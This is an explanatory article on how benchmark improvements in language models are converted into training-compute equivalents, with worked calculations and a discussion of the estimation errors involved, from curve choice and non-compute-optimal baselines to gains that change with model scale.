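# Measurement errors in converting benchmark gains into training-compute equivalents

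## What a training-compute equivalent measures

A training-compute equivalent expresses an improvement in an AI model as an amount of training computation. Suppose a new prompt or a better dataset raises a model's test score by ten points. Researchers can report the ten points, or how much more computation the old version would have needed in training to gain them. The second figure is usually called the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. Most published CEGs concern language models.

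### Training compute, benchmarks and scaling curves

Training sets a model's parameters, its internal numbers, by running it over large amounts of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures that run from 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Training compute doesn't include inference compute, which is the number of operations a trained model uses each time it answers.

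A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, and the score is the share of correct answers. Researchers also use a more basic measure called validation loss, a model's average error in predicting text it did not see in training, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training. He points out that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Loss also cannot be used to compare models trained on different kinds of text. For both reasons, many conversions start from benchmark scores, even though these are noisier.

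A scaling curve relates training compute to performance for one family of models. Researchers draw it by training several models of the same design with different amounts of compute and plotting the results, usually with compute on a logarithmic scale. The curve is a fair guide to how compute affects performance only if the models are compute-optimal, meaning that their developers split the compute between model size and amount of data in the way that gives the best performance.

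### Why ten points on one test are not ten points on another

Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how quickly scores climb as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give this a simple mathematical form, which they fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope α. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

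The S-shape alone makes percentage points incomparable. On a benchmark that follows this formula, climbing from 85% to 95% takes about three times as much added capability as climbing from 50% to 60%. On another benchmark with half the slope, each climb takes twice as much. At the ends of the scale, the score hardly changes as capability grows. For example, GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. Real tests also deviate from the formula because random guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

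The formula treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit is a simplification. Whether or not that assumption holds, raw points are hard to compare across tests. Some tests don't use percentages, and there is no obvious way to convert between ten more correct answers in a hundred and a 10% fall in prediction error.

Training compute can serve as a common unit for gains on different benchmarks, because more of it tends to improve results on a wide variety of tasks. A model family might gain ten points on a trivia test from three times the compute, but need thirty times the compute to gain ten points on a mathematics test. A method that adds ten points to either score would then have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 3 on the trivia test and 30 on the mathematics test. Because a CEG depends on how steeply scores rise with compute, it can be large either because the method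 helps a lot or because extra compute helps very little.

### The calculation

The term and the procedure come from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They were interested in post-training enhancements, which are methods that developers apply after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to use a web browser. (They credit a similar idea to work by Hilton and colleagues on reinforcement learning.) The calculation has four steps:

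1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

All the models should be compute-optimal, and the hypothetical extra compute should go into more of the same general training, not into practice on the task. Davidson and colleagues introduce the idea with a toy example in which the enhanced model performs as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. To illustrate with invented scores, if a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40% without the enhancement and 50% with it, and the ordinary scaling curve reaches 50% at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the CEG is again 5. A CEG of 1 means the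 enhancement didn't improve performance, and a CEG below 1 means it made performance worse.

Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, but step 3 is the source of most of the difficulty because it requires an estimate about a model that often does not exist. Researchers can get around this by using an existing larger model for comparison, as the survey does with Toolformer. Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and its training took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The much larger GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and had no such tools, scored lower on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Matching Toolformer without tools would therefore have taken more than GPT-3's compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the CEG on those tests above 20. This lower bound is somewhat noisy because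 the two models differ in more than size and tools.

A CEG can also measure how much compute a method saves at equal performance. A CEG of 2 then means reaching the same loss with half the compute, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach, dividing the compute of the baseline model by that of a more efficient model that performs equally well. Its figure for the transformer comes from the translation results in the paper that introduced the design. The best earlier English-to-German system used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the basic transformer outscored it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a ratio of a little over 23.

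The two readings give the same number only if the gain is the same at every scale. If a method helps large models more than small ones, the result depends on the scale at which the gain is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines the CEG as a function of compute, and a single multiplier is the value of that function at one chosen compute level.

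Effective compute is the CEG multiplied by the training compute actually used. A developer who trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a method with a CEG of 5 has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. In a newsletter post on software progress, the research group Epoch AI explains that a better method shifts the scaling curve to the left, so the same training compute achieves performance that would have required several times more on the old curve. Effective compute is expressed in FLOP, but the developer did not perform that many operations, and in extreme cases nobody could. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* noted in 2025 that a very large CEG can imply a training run for which not enough text exists.

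### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues converted scores from other researchers' papers, usually one paper per method, into training-compute equivalents. They ran no experiments themselves. They sorted the methods into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organize a model's work into steps or pass information between copies of it), solution choice (generating many answers and picking one) and data for fine-tuning (a short additional round of training). The table gives one example of each type and the compute it requires.

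| Type | Example | CEG | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: prompting the model to reason step by step | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores and tests many possible solutions | above 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |
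| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science and technical benchmarks, above 67 on mathematics | about 10% | 1 |

Most of the methods had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a typical range of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. The main finding was that a developer could use a tiny fraction of the compute to get an improvement that would otherwise have required a far bigger training run. However, several of the methods that need little compute upfront use more compute for every answer, as the last column of the table shows.

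Davidson and colleagues say they lack high confidence in each estimate but think the set as a whole is informative. Their CEG of more than 9 for chain of thought, for example, comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. When they repeated the estimate with a different family of models, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, and the eighth gave no meaningful result. They give no CEG for some scaffolding methods, because no value of C′ exists if a bare language model cannot do the task at any size.

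The survey is still relevant because it introduced the framework. Its numbers are for models from 2020 to 2023, such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4. They are a poor guide to how much the same methods would add to a 2026 model, whose ordinary training may already include several of them.

Davidson and colleagues also warn, about their toy example, that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not mean the method is as useful overall as five times the training compute. Extra training tends to help across domains, while many enhancements help in only one. Toolformer had a translation system among its tools but showed no significant gain in translation, so its CEG there is about 1. The spread was wider for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its CEG was above 3,900 when measured by human raters' preferences, which its training targeted, above 130 on a few language benchmarks,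 and about 1 on many others, where there was no gain.

The measured efficiency gain from changing the main training run also depends on the text used to test it. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the company Magic, compares Magic's training recipe with that of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, by their loss on three sets of text. It reports an efficiency advantage for Magic of 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Magic is reporting on its own product, but even if the figures are accurate, they don't establish which of the three should count as the recipe's efficiency.

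### Who uses these figures

Researchers use training-compute equivalents to compare methods that have no other common scale. Epoch AI calls the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) a standard way of quantifying what a new algorithm contributes, and applied it to reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. On GPQA Diamond, the improvement from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1, its likely successor, was equivalent to about a 9-fold increase in training compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used the same kind of conversion to divide the credit for progress from 2019 to 2025 between data and model design. They trained small models on each year's public data with each year's public model design and scored them on a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and model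 design improved it 3.7-fold.

Forecasters need training-compute equivalents because compute is easier to project than capability. If better methods keep multiplying the value of each operation, a given level of ability arrives sooner, and more organizations can afford it. Many models of whether AI systems that improve their own software would set off a runaway acceleration also depend partly on numbers of this kind. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at how AI companies calculate the efficiency gains they are rumored to see. He suggests that a company uses last year's scaling curve to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match this year's model, then divides that by the compute it actually used. In his made-up example, that is 10²⁶ over 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3. Companies now publicly credit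 better algorithms for gains in capability. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that they account for a large part of the recent rise in AI capability, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

The third use is setting safety margins. Some rules for AI apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute, yet a model below that threshold can improve after release as people find better ways to use it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators could allow for this with a buffer stated in equivalent training compute. Such a buffer would be needlessly strict if the CEG were overestimated and too small if it were underestimated.

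Anyone relying on a figure like this for any of these purposes needs to know which tests the researchers used to measure the gain, and how they, or the people whose results they borrowed, chose those tests and the models to compare. They also need to know whether the researchers measured the method alone or together with the other methods that a finished system would use.

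## Calculating the equivalent from published scores

Most people who need a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) cannot train models to measure one, so they have to estimate C′, the compute needed without the method, from published scores. They can look for a larger model that scores about as well, draw a straight line through the scores of several models, or fit an S-shaped curve. The choice depends mostly on how many models without the method have published scores on the benchmark.

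### A matched pair of models

If a small model with the method outscores a larger plain model, the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller's is a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain, as in the comparison of Toolformer with GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues used such pairs where they could, and preferred pairs that shared an architecture and training procedure.

Davidson and colleagues took one of their pairs from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems. The baseline was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on 7,500 of the problems. For verification, Cobbe and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. On a test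 problem, the first model writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks one. With the full training set, a model of about 6 billion parameters with a verifier beat the fine-tuned model of 175 billion. All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens (word fragments), so their training compute is proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the CEG above 26, which is 175 divided by 6.7, the smaller model's size in billions before rounding.

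The true figure could be far above 26, but comparing this pair of models could not have revealed it. Google's PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and were all trained on the same amount of text, so a pair that includes the largest can only give a bound of about 9 or about 67, which is why both numbers recur in the 2023 survey. When several pairs qualified on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest ratio. This is sensible if the gain is the same at every scale, because the highest lower bound is the most informative. But if the gain changes with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues allow, the highest ratio describes the most favorable scale.

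A score just below a larger model's can also help estimate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific papers scored slightly below the plain 540-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, so its CEG on that benchmark is somewhat less than 9.

The compute ratio itself may be a guess. For the LATS agent, Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports scores of 83.8% for GPT-3.5 with LATS and 80.1% for plain GPT-4, a difference of about six problems. The CEG of more than 10 relies on outside estimates of training compute, about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, because the exact figures are not public.

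### A straight line through the baseline scores

With scores for plain models at several levels of compute, researchers can fit a line:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

The slope b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. Writing the equation once for the plain score and once for the improved score, then subtracting, gives:

log₁₀(CEG) = score gain / b

When there are only two plain models, one with R times the compute of the other and a score d points higher, the same formula becomes CEG = R^(gain/d).

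Davidson and colleagues applied this method to process supervision. An ordinary verifier is trained on whether the final answer is right, so it can reward a solution that got there by luck. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) instead trained a verifier on human judgments of every step. They used models at two scales, the smaller trained with roughly 200 times less compute than the larger. On a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the ordinary verifier reached 52% at the small scale and 72% at the large one, a difference of 20 points. Process supervision added about 8 points, so the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

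That 20-point difference partly reflects differences in training data as well as compute. The large ordinary verifier learned from final-answer checks on 100 solutions per problem, while the small one learned from up to 200. Davidson and colleagues chose the better of the small verifier's two versions as the baseline, and that version took its labels from the large process-supervised verifier. The estimate is still fairly stable, because 8 points is well inside the 20-point range between the two baselines. If the compute ratio were 100 or 400 instead of 200, the CEG would be about 6 or 11.

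The LATS estimate on HotpotQA is much less stable. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 scored 71% with LATS and 32% with ReAct, a gain of 39 points. ReAct, introduced in *ReAct* (2022), is a prompting method that has a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searches. Davidson and colleagues took the slope from *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which reports HotpotQA scores of 22.4% for GPT-3.5 and 37.2% for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. That is about 15 points for an estimated tenfold increase in compute, so the 39-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400.

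The gain here is 2.6 times the difference between the baselines, so the line extends far past the last measured point, and the further it extends, the more any error in the slope affects the estimate. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Gain / slope | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 39 / 15 | about 400 |
| Slope of 20 points per tenfold compute | 39 / 20 | about 90 |
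| Slope of 10 points per tenfold compute | 39 / 10 | about 8,000 |
| Slope from the chain-of-thought scores in *FireAct* | 39 / 17 | about 200 |
| Slope from the ReAct scores in *FireAct* | 39 / 10.6 | about 4,800 |
| GPT-4 used 5 times GPT-3.5's compute, not 10 | 39 / 21.5 | about 66 |
| GPT-4 used 20 times GPT-3.5's compute, not 10 | 39 / 11.5 | about 2,400 |
| LATS built on ReAct alone, which scored 63% | 31 / 15 | about 120 |

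All of these inputs are defensible. The 39 points are a gain over ReAct, which is a good reason to use the ReAct slope, and doing so makes the CEG twelve times larger than the published figure. Sampling error adds to the spread, because Zhou and colleagues used only 100 questions. One standard error on a score of 71% is therefore about 4.5 points, enough to double or halve the result. They also told the agent whether each answer was correct and let it try up to 50 times, so some of the gain comes from that feedback and from a large amount of inference compute.

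A slope taken from two models of different families can even be negative. With ReAct prompting on HotpotQA, *ReAct* reports 29.4% for the largest PaLM model and 30.8% for a version of GPT-3, although PaLM was trained with about eight times the compute. The paper suggests that GPT-3 did better because of its instruction training. With those two scores as the baseline, the formula would give LATS a CEG far below 1, wrongly implying that a 39-point improvement made the model worse.

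Davidson and colleagues call the figure of 400 very uncertain. Under their written procedure, a CEG should be estimated from a fit only if there are plain models at three or more scales and a simple curve fits them well. The LATS and process-supervision estimates each use plain models at only two scales. Three points are still few, but unlike two, they can show that the relationship isn't a straight line.

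### An S-shaped curve

A straight line has no top or bottom. Extended far enough, it predicts scores above 100%, or below what random guessing would earn. A sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ used earlier to describe benchmark scores, avoids both problems:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(a + b × log₁₀(compute))

Inverting the logistic curve means expressing each score as a share x of the distance from floor to ceiling, then converting that share to log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). Log-odds are linear in log compute, so log₁₀(CEG) is the gain in log-odds divided by the slope b.

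The choice of curve can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a method adds 30 points on a hypothetical four-option test with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%. If plain models score 30% and then 35% after a tenfold increase in compute, and the method lifts the second model to 65%, a straight line gives a CEG of a million. A sigmoid gives about 410, because it accounts for scores rising faster once models rise above chance. Near the ceiling, the straight line underestimates the CEG instead. If the same tenfold increase takes plain models from 50% to 60%, and the method lifts the second model to 90%, the line gives 1,000 and the sigmoid about 3,800, because the last points before the ceiling take more compute to gain.

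The sigmoid has its own weakness because someone has to choose the ceiling. If mistakes in the answer key prevent any model from scoring above 95%, the CEG in the last example rises from 3,800 to about 23,000. It is safer to avoid converting scores near either end of the range.

Epoch AI used a sigmoid to estimate that reasoning training was worth about a 9-fold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond. It fitted the curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. Among other model families, Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, and Gemini had no compute estimates. For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training, and got CEGs between 1 and 100, with a central estimate around 10.

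Epoch AI also warns that its curve may be too steep. Later GPT models used better training methods as well as more compute, but the fit attributes the whole improvement to compute. A curve that is too steep underestimates the extra compute needed to reach o1's score, so the CEG comes out too low.

Epoch AI divides by the actual compute of the plain model. If that model scores above the fitted curve, the CEG includes the excess as part of the method's gain. With a line that rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a plain model 5 points above the line would inflate the CEG by a factor of about 3. Subtracting the two scores first, as in the LATS calculation, avoids this error.

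*InfiX-V1* (2026) proposes a different curve, compute = K × (1 − score)^(−1/α), where K depends on the training recipe. It assumes that each additional point takes more compute as a model nears a perfect score. The CEG then depends only on α and the factor by which the method reduces the error rate, so going from 20% errors to 10% gives the same CEG as going from 10% to 5%. The curve accounts for the maximum possible score but not for correct answers a model gets by guessing.

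Validation loss curves are smoother than benchmark score curves, and papers on model design usually invert the loss curves. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a change to how a transformer tracks word order, joins the losses of its compute-optimal baseline models with straight segments and finds where that curve reaches the new model's loss. *M3Former* (2026) fits a smooth curve and reports how large an ordinary transformer would have to be to match its design. That size must then be converted into a CEG. Its baseline models have 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model k times larger is also trained on k times as much text and takes k² times the compute. Matching a transformer of twice the size is therefore a CEG of 4. It would be a CEG of 2 with GPT-3 or PaLM, whose models were all trained on the same amount of text.

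### Flat curves and tasks that plain models cannot do

Dividing by the slope can make the CEG misleadingly large when the slope is small. A method that adds 5 points has a CEG of about 3 if plain models gain 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute. The CEG rises to about 320 if they gain 2 points and to ten billion if they gain half a point, although the method still adds only 5 points.

This is a practical problem because some methods help most on tasks where extra compute raises scores least. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), who introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, think it helps most on hard multi-step tasks, with a large model, when "the scaling curve is relatively flat". Their clearest example is GSM8K. On such a test, the score gain is unusually large and the slope is unusually small, and both raise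 the CEG. The survey's most extreme results include a CEG of 1,200,000 from a straight-line fit on a mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of these fitted figures implausible.

A very high compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on a flat curve is still informative, because it means that training a larger model of the same kind is a poor way to get the same improvement. But reports should include the score gain and the curve's slope alongside the CEG.

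The CEG is undefined for many agent scaffolds because no plain model can do their tasks at all. Davidson and colleagues describe one that plays Minecraft and saves the skills it learns as code, and another that plans chemical syntheses and sends instructions to laboratory equipment. They suggest comparing one agent design with another on the same tasks, or using tests such as HumanEval that plain models can also do. The first option gives a real CEG, but it measures the gain over the older agent, so it shouldn't be listed with gains over a plain model.

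If every plain model tested so far scores zero on a task, a larger one might still succeed, so a C′ may exist, but it can't be estimated from the scores. A fitted curve can also fail to give a C′. On the curve in *M3Former*, no amount of compute takes the loss below a fixed minimum, and a sigmoid has no solution for a score above its ceiling. The right entry in all these cases is "no estimate", not a very large number.

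### Baselines that are not compute-optimal

Every procedure so far treats the plain models' scores as the best that their compute could buy. Often they aren't. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find the best division of compute between model size and data. One of their approaches was to fit the loss with this formula:

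loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model. Compute is about 6ND, so for a fixed budget a larger N means a smaller D. The exponents α and β are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if they are exactly equal, the loss is lowest when A/N^α equals B/D^α. The best number of tokens per parameter is then (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the budget. This is 20 when α is 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A.

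Most large models before 2022 were far from that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists GPT-3 at about 1.7 tokens per parameter and DeepMind's Gopher at about 1. To test the effect, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on many benchmarks, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On a test where ten times the compute adds 15 points, a 7-point shortfall in the baseline would change the estimate of C′ by a factor of about 3.

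If the larger plain model is badly balanced, it scores lower than its compute could have achieved, so the baseline curve looks too flat and the CEG comes out too high. If the smaller one is badly balanced, the curve looks too steep and the CEG comes out too low. Poor balance also affects matched pairs, because a large plain model trained on too little data is easy to beat, and the compute ratio is then no longer a true lower bound.

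PaLM has both kinds of imbalance. All three sizes trained on 780 billion tokens, which is nearly 100 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, about 13 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest. Comparing the middle and largest models overstates the CEG, because the middle one is reasonably balanced and the largest is badly undertrained. Between the smallest and largest, the two errors partly offset each other, but Davidson and colleagues still expect the result to be too high.

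If the developer has published both figures, dividing a model's training tokens by its parameters shows whether it was trained near the ratio of about 20 that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may deliberately choose a higher ratio, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. Scores from a model far from 20 still make a poor baseline curve unless the other models on the curve have a similar ratio.

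### Two estimates for chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting is the only method for which the 2023 survey has two independent sets of scores. The first comes from Wei and colleagues, who put a few worked examples with written reasoning into the prompt. On GSM8K and another set of mathematics word problems, this raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model's score more than switching to the 540-billion model did, so the CEG is about 9 or more. A test of whether statements about sports are plausible also gave a CEG of about 9. On a task of joining the last letters of the words in a name, prompting improved the score more than switching from the smallest PaLM model to the largest did, so the CEG is above 67. Other benchmarks showed smaller gains.

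Because PaLM is a badly balanced family, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with scores from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). That paper is about whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, but it also reports accuracy with and without the reasoning for models of several sizes on eight multiple-choice tests. Davidson and colleagues drew a line between the scores without reasoning at 52 and 175 billion parameters, and used it to convert the gain from reasoning at 52 billion into a training-compute equivalent.

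| Test | Content | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choosing the best continuation of a text | 2 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 1.7 |
| ARC (Challenge) | harder grade-school science | 1.5 |
| ARC (Easy) | grade-school science | 1.4 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 1.4 |
| LogiQA | logical reasoning | 1.3 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 1.2 |
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 0.05 |

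The 0.05 for AQuA is meaningless, as Davidson and colleagues point out. Without step-by-step reasoning, the 175-billion-parameter model did worse on AQuA than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the slope in the formula was negative. Taken literally, 0.05 would mean that step-by-step reasoning was as harmful as cutting training compute by a factor of 20, but Lanham and colleagues found that it raised the largest model's accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, by far the biggest improvement on any of the eight tests.

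The HellaSwag figure is also suspect. It is the highest in the table, yet the reasoning lowered the largest model's accuracy on that test from 71% to 66%. The effect may differ between the two model sizes, but dividing a drop in accuracy by a negative slope also produces a CEG above 1, so a figure like this needs checking against the raw scores.

The calculation assumes that both models trained on the same number of tokens. The study does not state this, and Davidson and colleagues inferred it from the developer's earlier practice. If the larger model had received proportionally more tokens, as the compute-optimal rule requires, each CEG would have to be squared, and the range of 1.2 to 2 would become about 1.4 to 4, still well below 9.

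PaLM's poor balance can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because the tasks differed too. Apart from AQuA, the tests in the second set involve little mathematics or symbol manipulation, and some left almost no room for improvement. For example, the largest model already scored 96% on ARC (Easy) without any reasoning. Wei and colleagues likewise saw little benefit on one-step problems that PaLM could already solve. The large gain on AQuA suggests that the type of task accounts for a good part of the gap. The models in the second set had also been trained as chat assistants, and their prompt told them to think step by step but gave no worked examples. To separate these influences, one well-balanced family of models would have to be tested on both sets of tasks with the same prompt. Without that test, anyone who quotes a CEG of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting should say that it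 applies to PaLM on a few reasoning tests.

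## How the result depends on model size and on the reference method

Researchers usually measure a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on models much smaller than the ones they want to apply it to. The measured CEG applies to the larger models only if the method saves the same share of compute at every scale, and two of the most important changes in the history of language models did not. The CEG also depends on the reference method, the older training method whose scaling curve serves as the baseline.

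### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues write the CEG as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C/f(C). For example, if f(C) is 10 at C = 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to match a model trained the old way with 10²⁰ FLOP.

Validation loss tends to fall as a power of compute, once researchers subtract the irreducible loss that would remain even for an ideal model. The two scaling curves are then:

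old method: loss = a₁ × C^(−s₁)

new method: loss = a₂ × C^(−s₂)

On logarithmic axes both are straight lines, and s₁ and s₂ are their slopes. Setting the loss of the old method at C equal to the loss of the new method at C/f(C) gives:

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/s₂) × C^(1 − s₁/s₂)

If the slopes are equal, the last exponent is zero and the CEG is the same at every scale, so one measurement is enough to find it. If the new method's line is steeper, the CEG grows with compute. If it is flatter, the CEG shrinks with compute and is below 1 beyond the point where the lines cross.

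### LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tested this on the largest design change in recent language modeling, the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to transformers. Many language models were LSTMs until about 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer processes all the tokens of a passage together.

The experiment used transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million, all trained on the same web text. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) separately for each design. They also trained a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components. The fits use only the best results for each amount of compute, from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward, with an irreducible loss of 1.9.

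| Design | Coefficient a | Slope s |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. The 29-fold figure seems to extrapolate slightly beyond the LSTM data, because an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach that loss according to the fitted curve, and the largest LSTM, with 40 training tokens per parameter, would have used only about 10¹⁷.

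The modern and retro transformers have nearly the same slope, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the four newer components as constant. That is reasonable within the range they tested. Over a long extrapolation, however, even a slope difference of 0.004, taken at face value, would nearly double the gain between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

### Whose compute is C?

When the CEG changes with scale, its two readings, compute saved and extra compute needed, give different numbers. The function f(C) gives the saving when the old method uses C. The four-step calculation of Davidson and colleagues starts from a model that already has the improvement, so it gives the extra compute that the old method would need when the new one uses C. The formula for that is:

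g(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/s₁) × C^(s₂/s₁ − 1)

For parallel curves f and g are equal. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, the published fits give very different results.

| C, in FLOP | Compute saved if the LSTM uses C | Extra compute needed if the transformer uses C |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 times | 15 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 times | 91 times |
| 10²⁰ | 93 times | 540 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365 times | 3,600 times |

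The last row shows the compute level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. Its two figures differ by a factor of ten, although both are correct for the same two curves. All these values are approximate because the fits are rounded. At the two loss thresholds above, the rounded fits give gaps of 7 and 25 instead of the published 7.9 and 29.

The paper's formal definition uses the old method's compute, but its headline figures seem to use the new method's. It attributes a 1,309-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to scale-dependent changes. The rounded fits for the LSTM and the retro transformer give a gain of about 1,400 if that is the transformer's compute and about 230 if it is the LSTM's. A CEG that varies with scale is therefore ambiguous unless it is quoted with both the compute level and which of the two models used it.

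### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The gain from changing how developers divide compute between model size and data can also depend on scale. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at the same rate.

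Gundlach and colleagues worked out the gain from switching rules without training any models. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula as the truth, calculated the loss that a developer following the 2020 rule would get from compute C, and asked how little compute would reach the same loss with the best division. Under the 2020 rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, so ten times the compute means about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Their formula gives these values:

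| Compute under the 2020 rule, in FLOP | Tokens per parameter | CEG of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | about 560 | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | about 23 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | about 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | about 0.1 | 18 |

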